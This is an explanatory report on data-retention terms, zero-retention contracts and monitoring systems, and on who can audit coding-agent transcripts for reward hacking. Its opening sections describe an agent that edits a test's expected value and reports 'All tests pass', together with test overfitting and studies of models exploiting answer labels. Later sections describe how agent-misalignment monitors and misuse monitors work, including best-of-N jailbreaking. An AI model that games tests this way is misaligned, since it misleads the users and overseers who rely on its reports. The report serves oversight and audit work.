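# Who can audit AI agent transcripts: data-retention terms, deployment modes and the verification of reward hacking

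## What an audit of agent transcripts needs

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, change files and search the web, working step by step until it reports that the task is done. An agent transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning where available, each tool call (the model's request to run a command or edit a file, for example), the tool's output, and the messages to the user. Auditing a transcript means reading it, or having software read it, to find out how the agent got to its result.

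Reward hacking, also called task gaming, is getting a task scored or accepted as done by means that defeat its purpose. Anyone who checks only whether the task got done will mistake the result for honest work.

Several parties handle a transcript, and contracts treat them differently. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic (the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code) or OpenAI (the GPT models and the coding agent Codex). The customer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. The user is the person who works with the model directly, often one of the customer's employees. An intermediary, such as a cloud platform or the maker of a coding tool, often handles the traffic between the customer and the developer.

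### A test with an edited answer

Suppose a programmer at a wholesaler asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test is a small program that runs software and compares the result with an expected value. This one checks the price of a £100 order with a 10% discount and 20% tax, and expects £108. The software returns £120 because a recent code change dropped the discount. The agent runs the test, which fails, opens the pricing code and then the test, changes the 108 in the test to 120, runs all the tests again and writes, "Fixed. All tests pass."

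The message is true, because all the tests pass. But the wholesaler now overcharges by £12 on such an order, and one of its tests will fail if anyone restores the discount.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies reward hacking in software tasks, calls this test-oracle tampering, meaning a change to whatever decides correctness, such as assertions, expected outputs or skipped tests. In a closely related hack, visible-test overfitting, the agent leaves the test alone and writes code that recognises the test's input, so the code returns 108 for this order but still gets every other order wrong.

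If the wholesaler had abolished the discount last month and nobody had updated the test, £120 would be the right price and the same edit would be the repair the programmer wanted. The changed lines and the agent's closing message would be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to see earlier parts of the run, including whether the instructions mentioned the discount, whether the agent looked for the pricing rule before changing the number, and what reasoning it recorded. The transcript might not settle the matter, since the agent could have guessed correctly, but it holds evidence that the final files don't. In one case from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on Django, a widely used web framework, added a file to the test directory while acknowledging a constraint on modifying tests. A list of changes would show the new file but not the acknowledgement.

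How much an auditor has to see also depends on the definition of reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses an act-based definition, which counts any edit to the test files or expected values, whatever the result, but not merely reading them. The experiment checks for special-cased code and edited test files through separate channels, which can give different results. The definition is easy to apply, but the paper acknowledges that some of the episodes it counts ended in a correct answer. It fits the experiment better than the wholesaler's case because some of the experiment's agents worked under a written policy against test manipulation, while the programmer gave no such instruction. An outcome-based definition would not count the honest repair as reward hacking, but applying it requires someone who knows the right price.

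Benchmarks avoid this problem by using hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming tasks in which an agent could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files, and compared three ways of catching this: tests the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a judge model (a language model given a rubric and asked whether a behaviour occurred). The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved on it only slightly. This result is encouraging for audits of real work, which usually have no hidden tests and must rely on the record, but less so for ambiguous cases such as the abolished discount.

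### From the laptop to the server

A transcript can be copied at almost every point between the programmer and the model. Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents its data flow in some detail.

The program runs on the programmer's laptop and the model runs on remote servers. The program sends a request, the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out and sends back the output, and the loop repeats. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the command-line and text-editing tools as running in the customer's own environment. The edit to the test therefore happens on the laptop, but the server sends the instruction to make it and receives the result. Each request normally includes the conversation so far, so anyone who can read the last request can read most of the run.

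According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code stores the first copy of a session transcript on the laptop in plain text, for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. The customer can make a second copy by exporting data. Anthropic says Claude Code can export usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting such data, and certain deployments of the Claude desktop app can send the full text of requests and responses to a collector that the customer runs. Anthropic receives none of that exported content.

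The traffic may also pass through an intermediary, such as a proxy or a cloud platform. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the desktop app stores conversation content on the device and sends it only to that platform. The cloud company's terms then govern any copy on the platform.

Without such a platform in between, requests go directly to the developer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and some features need to store more data to work. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models. Its documents differ on its other models. In May 2026, Anthropic gave 30 days as the standard for commercial Claude Code accounts, but according to the December version of *API and data retention*,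 it does not keep conversation content by default. Zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, removes most of these copies, with stated exceptions.

Large customers may have another copy on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, from August 2026, announced that compliance and security teams at Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve a single record of each session, including prompts, responses and tool activity. Anthropic stores the records of sessions on users' machines for six years by default, unless the customer has set a shorter or longer finite period. A session can therefore be deleted from the laptop after a month but remain on a server until 2032. But Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ, explains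 that activity is recorded when a request reaches Anthropic's servers, so the record excludes anything that stays on the device. If the programmer later corrects the 120 by hand, the record still ends with the agent's edit. The record also omits Claude Code sessions that run through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and those where the user signs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console.

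Users create copies too. The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and the company keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to a separate request to share the session, Claude Code uploads the transcript, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and the raw log file, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. If the agent calls an outside service, the operator of that service holds whatever the agent sent, under its own terms.

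### Who could see the edit

For the wholesaler's run, the copies come down to this:

| Party | What it could see | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The whole run on screen, the changed line, the copy on the laptop | Often, time or a reason to look |
| The customer's managers | The changed code, usage and cost figures, on some plans the transcript | The transcript, if the session took a route outside the compliance record |
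| The intermediary | Requests and responses that pass through it | Files the agent never opened, and whatever the programmer did afterwards |
| The developer | Requests and responses that reach it, for as long as it keeps them | The wholesaler's pricing rule, unless it came up in the conversation |
| An outside researcher | Nothing, unless the programmer works in public | All the rest |

The user is best placed to see an agent's steps but may well not check them, since the point of having an agent is to delegate those steps. *Chasing the Public Score* studies people who supervise an agent mainly by asking for a better reported score. In a preliminary task where the workspace contained the answer labels, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds of such requests, and a user who watched only the score would have seen steady progress.

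The records managers can see depend on which product their company bought. OpenAI says its equivalent of the compliance record gives Enterprise and Edu customers logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspace. Ordinary usage figures are little help, because they can show when an agent edited a file but not whether the edit fixed anything.

Outside researchers have to work with what people publish. *SWE-chat* describes what it calls the first large-scale dataset of real coding-agent sessions, collected from public code repositories. At the time of the paper, the dataset held 6,000 sessions, with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. Because the sessions come from public repositories, the dataset could include an open-source developer's edited test but not the wholesaler's.

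### Four conditions

An audit of reward hacking needs four things to be true at once.

1. The record exists. Somebody's software wrote the run down, with enough of the tool calls and outputs to reconstruct what happened, and nobody has deleted it since.
2. Some party holds it. There is an identifiable person or organisation that can produce the record. Ten thousand laptops with a month of sessions each are a great many records and no collection.
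3. That party may read it for this purpose. Holding a file and having leave to search it for reward hacking are different things, and a contract can allow one without the other.
4. Someone independent can check the result. Independent verification means a check by a party that does not depend on the claimant for the evidence or for leave to publish.

The wholesaler can handle the first three by itself. It has the laptop, owns the code, knows whether the discount still applies, and can find out in ten minutes what the agent did. That is enough to audit one run, but not to measure how often a given model edits tests across all the developer's customers. The developer is the obvious party to ask, but it may lack one customer's transcripts and lack permission to read another's. If it publishes a rate anyway, an outsider can't verify it without drawing a sample from the same transcripts.

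Transcripts need to be kept even before anyone has permission to audit them, because a regulator or court can sometimes grant that permission later, but nobody can recover a deleted transcript.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

The third condition causes more trouble than it seems to, because developers mostly keep transcripts to deal with misuse. In misuse, a person uses a model to do something harmful, such as writing malware or running a fraud, and the model may be following instructions perfectly. In the edited-test case, the person asked for honest work and the model misbehaved.

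Arguments about retention are nearly always about the first. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the 30-day rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. These include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI says it needs its abuse monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies and mitigate harmful uses of AI.

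Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, warns of "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior", but the signals it lists concern misuse: attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also argues mainly from the threat of bad actors, though it gives one example of misbehaviour by the model, in which an agent continues to act after the user has told it to stop.

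The same emphasis appears in the rules for staff access. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives eligible customers a record each time Anthropic personnel view or preserve their content, under one of four reason codes: a safety review, the response to an incident affecting the customer, an investigation of a policy violation, or a child-safety report. None of the codes is specifically for measuring how often the model games its tasks. "Safety review" covers usage-policy and safety investigations. It might apply to a session in which an agent did something alarming, but it is harder to apply to a random thousand sessions in which nothing seemed wrong. The codes only label human access, however, while the customer's agreement and the usage policies set the permitted purposes. Automated processing creates no access event, so if the agreement allowed it, a judge model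 could count edited tests across a customer's sessions without adding an entry to the customer's access record.

The two purposes also call for different samples. A search for misuse only has to find the attackers, but measuring the rate of reward hacking requires a known sample of ordinary sessions, including all those that were not flagged. A classifier built to find cyberattacks would not flag a pricing test. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, far beyond the 30-day minimum, but sessions selected that way are a poor guide to how the model treats a programmer with a failing test.

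An auditor could count edited tests while protecting users' privacy, because each edit sits inside a single session and can be counted without linking accounts or identifying anyone. That isn't possible when searching for a coordinated attack. But the auditor, or the auditor's software, would have to read the work of people who aren't suspected of anything, and a bank or a hospital may well object to that more than to a scan for intruders.

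## What zero-retention and enterprise terms remove

Companies that build on a model usually access it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The business terms for an API normally allow the model's developer to keep prompts and responses only for a fixed period, bar it from training on them, and let its staff look at them only for certain reasons. For customers who qualify, zero data retention (ZDR) shortens the period to almost nothing.

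### The ordinary terms

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API customers' data unless they opt in, but it does log the data to monitor for abuse. These logs cover all use of the API and can include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers (programs that sort content by risk). OpenAI usually keeps the logs for 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

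Features that store their own data can keep it for longer. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main ways of querying a model, stores each response for at least 30 days by default. A conversation saved through a separate endpoint (an address within the API that offers one function) stays until someone deletes it. The developer's servers can therefore hold two copies of a transcript, one for the developer's purposes and one for the customer's.

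If the wholesaler's agent had run on these terms, OpenAI would have kept the session with the edited test for about a month. Its staff could have read it for a reason the agreement recognised, such as a suspected breach of the usage policies, but an agent changing 108 to 120 in a pricing test wouldn't obviously have given them such a reason.

### What changes under ZDR

OpenAI has to approve customers for ZDR, and they must accept additional requirements and take responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. An approved customer chooses between two settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs but leaves every feature working, including those that store data. ZDR also keeps them out of the logs, but it overrides the storage setting, so OpenAI won't save a response even if the customer's program is set to store it. Either setting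 can apply to a whole organisation or to single projects. A bank could use ZDR for its trading systems but not for its public website, whose transcripts would go into the ordinary logs.

Some features fall outside ZDR, and OpenAI warns that they may store data even for customers who have it. They include the endpoints for agents, saved conversations, uploaded files, evaluations and batches of requests. This matters particularly for agents, which need a record of what they have already done. If a ZDR customer uses OpenAI's agents endpoint, that record may stay there until someone deletes it. A customer who keeps the agent's history on its own machines and resends it with each request leaves almost nothing with OpenAI.

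In that second case, the data OpenAI still keeps is short-lived and would be of little use to an auditor. OpenAI may cache encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation for up to 24 hours. When a program runs a request in the background and retrieves the answer later, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes.

OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material as they arrive and, whatever the customer's settings, keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects a possible case. The law requires OpenAI to report such material, as the company explains in a footnote to its description of ZDR.

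OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, and replace it with one of two arrangements called Private Retention and Safety Retention. The settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Prompts and responses in OpenAI's monitoring logs | Reading by OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Potentially all, normally for up to 30 days | Possible, to enforce policies and limit harmful use |
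| Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | None, apart from images and files in rare cases | Only in those rare cases |
| Private Retention | Encrypted copies, which may include flagged content and a sample of other requests | None, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Allowed for the flagged content |

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they could not get zero data retention (ZDR) on the usual terms.

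### Storing, training and reading

In its summary of ZDR, OpenAI promises that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request, that its personnel cannot review customer content, and that it does not train on enterprise data without the customer's consent. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, warns that a vendor can keep one of these promises to a customer while another doesn't apply. The three promises also affect an audit quite differently.

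A zero-retention promise affects the first two of the four conditions, that the record exists and that some party holds it. It removes the developer's copy, but the copy on the programmer's laptop and anything the wholesaler exports remain, so the wholesaler can still audit its own runs. If the wholesaler also lets its copies expire after a month, no record is left.

A promise not to train on customer data leaves all four conditions largely unchanged. OpenAI already makes this promise to customers on its default terms, and it still logs their sessions. Someone at the wholesaler who hears that "OpenAI doesn't use our data" would be wrong to conclude that nobody at OpenAI could see the edited test. It is less clear whether the promise allows a developer's staff to notice in the logs that their model rewrites expected values, then write new training exercises to discourage it. None of the customer's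 text enters the training data, but the customer's sessions have still influenced the next model, so a cautious lawyer might tell the staff not to use those logs.

A promise not to read affects the third condition, permission. The clearest case is Private Retention, under which OpenAI holds the record on its own infrastructure but no employee may open it unless the law requires it. The "sample of other requests" in the table is close to what a measurement of reward hacking needs, since it isn't limited to sessions that looked suspicious. However, OpenAI keeps the sample for automated safety review, and no human can check the results against the text.

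Convective also points out that OpenAI's promise applies only to "personnel", so automated systems can still process the content. A judge model might therefore be allowed to read transcripts that employees may not. The results of *EvilGenie* suggest that this would be good enough for unambiguous hacks, but harder cases would call for human review, which would not be possible.

The fourth condition, an independent check, fails under all of these terms, including the default ones, because no standard term gives an outsider the right to see anything. ZDR makes this harder to fix, because a developer that wanted to invite an outside auditor would have no transcripts to show.

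A data-processing agreement usually sets such limits. Under this contract, one company handles data on another's behalf for purposes the contract lists, typically providing the service, securing it and enforcing the rules of use. If the contract lists no other purposes, the developer may hold a month of transcripts and still have no right to study them for reward hacking, because such a study serves the developer and the public rather than the customer who supplied the data.

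Whether the developer may count edited tests then depends largely on how the terms are worded. A clause about "improving the service" could plausibly cover such a count. OpenAI's stated purpose for its abuse logs, policing harmful use, fits less well. The programmer at the wholesaler used the agent for something harmless, though one could argue that the purpose extends to an agent deceiving its user. The customer and the developer could settle the question by adding a sentence that permits these counts.

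### What still runs

Automated safety checks still run under ZDR, while the developer is processing each request. For ZDR customers, OpenAI had relied on per-request checks, which evaluate each interaction individually and keep no content afterwards. In 2026, it began testing a new system that links interactions through encrypted logs.

Another OpenAI system is more relevant to reward hacking because it looks for mistakes by the agent rather than bad intentions in the user. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when transferring or accessing sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reviews the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can stop a conversation.

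Whether it covers a given run depends on how the customer's program talks to the model:

- Some programs use the Responses API together with a mechanism that carries context from one call to the next. This can be reasoning that persists between calls, a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) or OpenAI's compaction, which condenses a long conversation. OpenAI monitors these runs and can block them from continuing.
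- Others use the Responses API without any of those mechanisms. OpenAI monitors the runs and can send the customer an alert, but it does not stop them automatically.
- The system does not cover programs that use the Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply to them.

OpenAI's pages differ on which requests the monitoring covers. The help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* limits it to the Astra models and includes Responses API requests only where the program uses one of the context mechanisms. A customer whose program uses none of them should probably not count on the monitoring until OpenAI clarifies this.

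The monitoring runs asynchronously alongside the agent, without holding each action for approval. By the time the system detects a problem, the agent may have deleted a database, which stopping the conversation does not restore. The customer's program receives an error, and OpenAI advises the customer to halt further actions, preserve the tool calls and other records, and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

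A customer can also have alerts sent to its own server. The first message contains only an identifier, which the customer uses to fetch the alert. The alert shows whether OpenAI registered a block and identifies the request and response, so the customer can look up the affected work in its own records. Its reason field can be null, including for requests under ZDR. Any reason given describes only a category, without a transcript or full report. The OpenAI help article confirms that ZDR customers get no detailed explanation and cannot resume the conversation.

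These alerts are not a reliable measure of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against instructions, that the monitoring can miss problems, and that the alerts are not a complete audit history. A customer that wants a history has to record its own. This is slightly awkward for a customer that chose ZDR to have fewer copies of its data, because it must keep the records that the provider does not if it wants to find out what an alert was about.

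### The edited test under ZDR

If the wholesaler were on zero data retention (ZDR) terms, the misalignment monitoring would probably raise no alert for the same session, because changing a number in a test transfers no sensitive data and destroys nothing in the usual sense. The company would still go on overcharging its customers.

A per-request check designed to find reward hacking could do better. Each request normally includes the earlier conversation, so the last request before the agent's closing message would contain the failing test, the pricing code, the edit and the run in which everything passed. A judge model reading that request would have nearly everything a human auditor would want from the transcript.

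The check could miss the edit if the program had condensed the early part of a long session, because the summary might leave it out. It could also miss an edit made by a subagent, which would send its own requests, while the main agent's conversation might contain only a report that the test now passes. The check also wouldn't show whether the same agent had edited tests in 30 of the wholesaler's other projects, which would make the edit look more like a habit than an honest guess about a discount.

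The text is deleted after the check runs. The developer could still keep a tally, say 40 suspected edits in 10,000 sessions, without keeping any code, and could publish it if the agreement allowed. But nobody could open the 40 sessions to see in how many the discount really had been abolished, or search the other 9,960 for edits the check had missed. Anyone who wrote a better rubric the following month could apply it only to new sessions.

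### Why customers want ZDR

An agent's transcript contains whatever the agent opened, which can be much more than a person would paste into a chat. A coding agent may read a configuration file containing passwords while looking for something else. For many organisations, having a copy of such material stored on another company's servers is a serious problem.

Law firms have to consider privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. If an outside company stores those communications and its staff may read them, an opponent can argue that the firm has given up the protection, and try to obtain the copy. The argument might fail, but the firm would rather avoid the dispute. Owners of trade secrets have a similar concern, since the law generally protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it.

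An American hospital that wants to run an agent over patient records through OpenAI's API can't do so on the default terms, even if it favours audits. OpenAI's January 2026 list of endpoints eligible under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, required customers processing patient data to sign a healthcare addendum and use either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since also allowed Private Retention and Safety Retention.

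OpenAI also says that requiring customers to let a provider retain sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells zero data retention, but the obligations do exist.

Zero retention also protects customers from breaches, because a thief can't steal transcripts the provider didn't keep. This protection matters even when the provider is honest and the contract is excellent, and it is hard to see what an auditor could offer customers in return for giving it up. If a developer learns how often its model edits tests, the benefit goes mostly to other customers and the public, while a hospital whose records were in the sample carries the risk of a leak. Customers can reasonably refuse to take part, and a measurement that relies on volunteers will miss those who do.

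### Whether a customer can tell

All of this assumes that the provider does what it promised. A customer can't search a provider's disks to confirm that they are empty, but it can put canary tokens in its prompts. A canary token is bait, such as a password or web link that no legitimate system would use, so anyone who uses it must have got it from the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention settings.

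KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method in detail. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used AI services prompts that each contained unique secrets, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos could therefore trace any use of a secret to the prompt, model, route and privacy setting. It also tried to map the routes with image links, which exposed each system that fetched them, and faulty requests, which made each system pass on the error from the one behind it. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced ran through a system it couldn't identify.

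The three breaches were at hosting providers, companies that run models for others. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly also copied requests from real customers, which were passing through the same providers (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

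The thefts do not prove that the hosts had secretly stored ZDR data. Some of the keys in the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers from this that the attacker was copying requests as they came in. ZDR limits how long a provider keeps a request, and KBY Technologies points out that a retention setting could not have protected requests copied on arrival.

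Dragos's findings about an unnamed Chinese AI lab are more direct evidence of whether providers honour the promise. The lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection". In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the rest must have come from data the provider had stored.

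The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that Dragos identified MiniMax as having exposed confidential data even when users had opted out of retention. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of the affected requests were under zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax says it recorded only links and IP addresses, and that it has since disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

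If MiniMax is the lab in question, the two accounts may be compatible. KBY Technologies infers from the chat that someone was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log of complete links would have been enough to explain the chat. Even by MiniMax's account, a safety check caused parts of ZDR prompts to be kept after the requests ended.

Most of the terms that Dragos tested differed considerably from a ZDR contract with a large developer. Many of its prompts went through routers such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many hosts. The customer sets a privacy flag, but the request may then travel through several companies. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that every one of them can see the whole prompt and response, while the flag binds only the first. Dragos also found sellers on an open marketplace who offered models at the lowest price, turned on logging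 and collected the traffic.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use. Neither company has named its three providers, which may not be the same.

Dragos considers direct use of a major provider the smallest exposure available. But *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that Dragos's tests recorded large American providers fetching links after a request. Such a fetch shows that some software extracted the link from the prompt, but not that anyone stored the prompt, unless the fetch comes well after the request has ended.

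The findings therefore don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic broke a ZDR agreement, and a canary test couldn't prove that they complied either. A provider that kept every prompt or trained on them would pass as long as nobody followed the links.

Hardware offers another kind of check. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that some chips can isolate a model in a protected part of the machine and sign a certificate of exactly which code is running there. A customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and an outside auditor can later compare it with the published source code. Unlike a contract, the certificate gives the customer evidence of what the provider's software does with a prompt. Miller also notes that Phala, a host that runs models only in this way, was apparently among the three that OpenRouter removed.

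## Safety monitoring on logs the customer holds

A per-request check keeps no text after it runs, so it can't connect what a person asked on Monday with what they asked on Thursday. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that their most capable models needed cross-session monitoring, which is automated analysis that links many requests, sessions or accounts. This analysis needs stored content, but under zero data retention (ZDR) contracts the developer stored almost none. Most of the dispute that followed was about who should keep the logs.

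### From June to November

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. The notice in force that day, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, applied the rule on every platform that offered the models, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. An organisation with ZDR had to turn on retention wherever it wanted to use the models, but could keep ZDR in its other workspaces. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

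The notice included praise from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data-software company, and Stripe, a payments company. But CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

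OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule. On August 19, about a week after the risk report, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor across interactions while still offering zero data retention. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal read the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers. Databricks had endorsed Anthropic's rule in June.

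Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, alongside Fable 5.1. EFS stores the logs in the customer's cloud account. It wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models in the meantime. OpenAI started rolling out PSP to API customers on September 22, according to Convective. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that EFS had entered public beta.

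### The Covered Models terms

The Stack, a technology news site, explained at the time that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud. CX Today's headline overstates the change, because Anthropic kept the requirement.

By default, Anthropic still keeps prompts and responses from its Covered Models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Covered Models are those whose capabilities Anthropic thinks call for extra safeguards, and it now lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on every platform, and ordinary ZDR is unavailable in any workspace, Claude Enterprise organisation or cloud subscription with access to a Covered Model.

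The temporary exception lets eligible customers use ZDR with the three Fable models, but not with Mythos, and only for their own internal business applications. The wholesaler's coding agent would presumably qualify, but a chatbot for the shops it supplies probably wouldn't. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend the exception to their own business customers, under terms they agree with Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception.

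Two wholesalers could therefore run Fable 5.2 on the same kind of code in December 2026, and Anthropic might hold a month of transcripts from one and none from the other.

### The case for keeping a month of logs

Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends variations of a prompt until one works, shows why Anthropic wanted the logs. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past a per-request check, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A prompt that looked harmless enough to pass on its own looks like part of an attack when it is read alongside the 297 or so that the check stopped.

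A developer could catch the crudest attacks without storing any text, by counting the requests it blocks from each account. But the count doesn't help much if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, or if no single request deserves blocking. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might reasonably ask any of these questions. The developer would need to see both conversations to suspect an attack, and even then the person asking may be innocent.

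Real attacks also run across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic argues that even a large bank's traffic needs monitoring because, although the bank is unlikely to be running such an operation itself, somebody may have stolen its credentials. The requests would then arrive under the bank's name, and the main clue would be that they differ from the bank's normal requests. A monitor can't detect that difference without some record of normal traffic.

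The commercial risk makes it less likely that the rule is a pretext for collecting data. Anthropic also says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. OpenAI's agreement that per-request checks aren't enough is stronger evidence, because the company could have won customers by insisting that they were. However, neither company's announcement includes an estimate of how many attacks cross-session monitoring catches that per-request checks miss, so it is hard to say how much the stored logs improve safety.

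### The customers' reply

Much of the public information about the customers' objections comes from Anthropic, which worked with more than 100 of them on EFS and published testimonials from satisfied customers. The objections are still specific enough to be credible. According to Anthropic, a company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers, update its contracts with them, and meet internal rules on how the supplier stores and audits the data.

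Review by Anthropic's staff was a separate problem because many regulated companies must control who sees privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance. Anthropic promised a small group of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log of every access, but a log does not satisfy a rule that forbids outsiders from reading a document.

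CX Today says storage by Anthropic violates the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. That seems too strong as a general statement, since companies routinely have suppliers store personal data under contract. The Next Web's claim that such retention is "awkward to sign off" is more plausible.

The customers' best argument is that Anthropic doesn't need to hold the traffic on its own servers to monitor it for attacks. They can accept nearly everything Anthropic says about attacks, including that software may well need to read a month of traffic to find them. Large companies already monitor their own staff for insider threats, and their security teams know which activity is normal. When Anthropic built EFS, it effectively conceded that the traffic can be kept elsewhere.

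The concession may weaken monitoring. An attacker who uses stolen credentials from five banks leaves only part of the evidence with each, and neither company says in its announcement whether its system can connect one customer's logs with another's. The developer's own investigators also lose the chance to read an unfamiliar attack in full and learn from it.

### How Private Safety Processing works

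PSP starts with the same per-request checks that OpenAI already ran for ZDR customers. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, if a classifier then refers an interaction for closer review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

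Automated systems then examine related interactions together. When they find a possible risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act, such as by enforcing its usage policies, but its staff still can't open the content. The customer investigates in its own systems and can choose to share material with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation.

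With customer-controlled keys switched on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record, according to Convective. But the monitoring software still has to read the text. In OpenAI's general key-management service, the customer keeps a master key in its own cloud account and gives OpenAI's systems permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. If PSP works the same way, the customer can cut off access by withdrawing that permission, but until then OpenAI's software can read the records. The design of that software and the controls around it, rather than the encryption, would then keep OpenAI's staff out.

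OpenAI now also applies the name Private Safety Processing (PSP) to Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", which keeps the encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. In its August preview, OpenAI described a similar option in which the customer holds the encryption keys, but its current description of Private Retention doesn't specify who holds them. A customer told that its traffic goes through PSP should ask which version it has.

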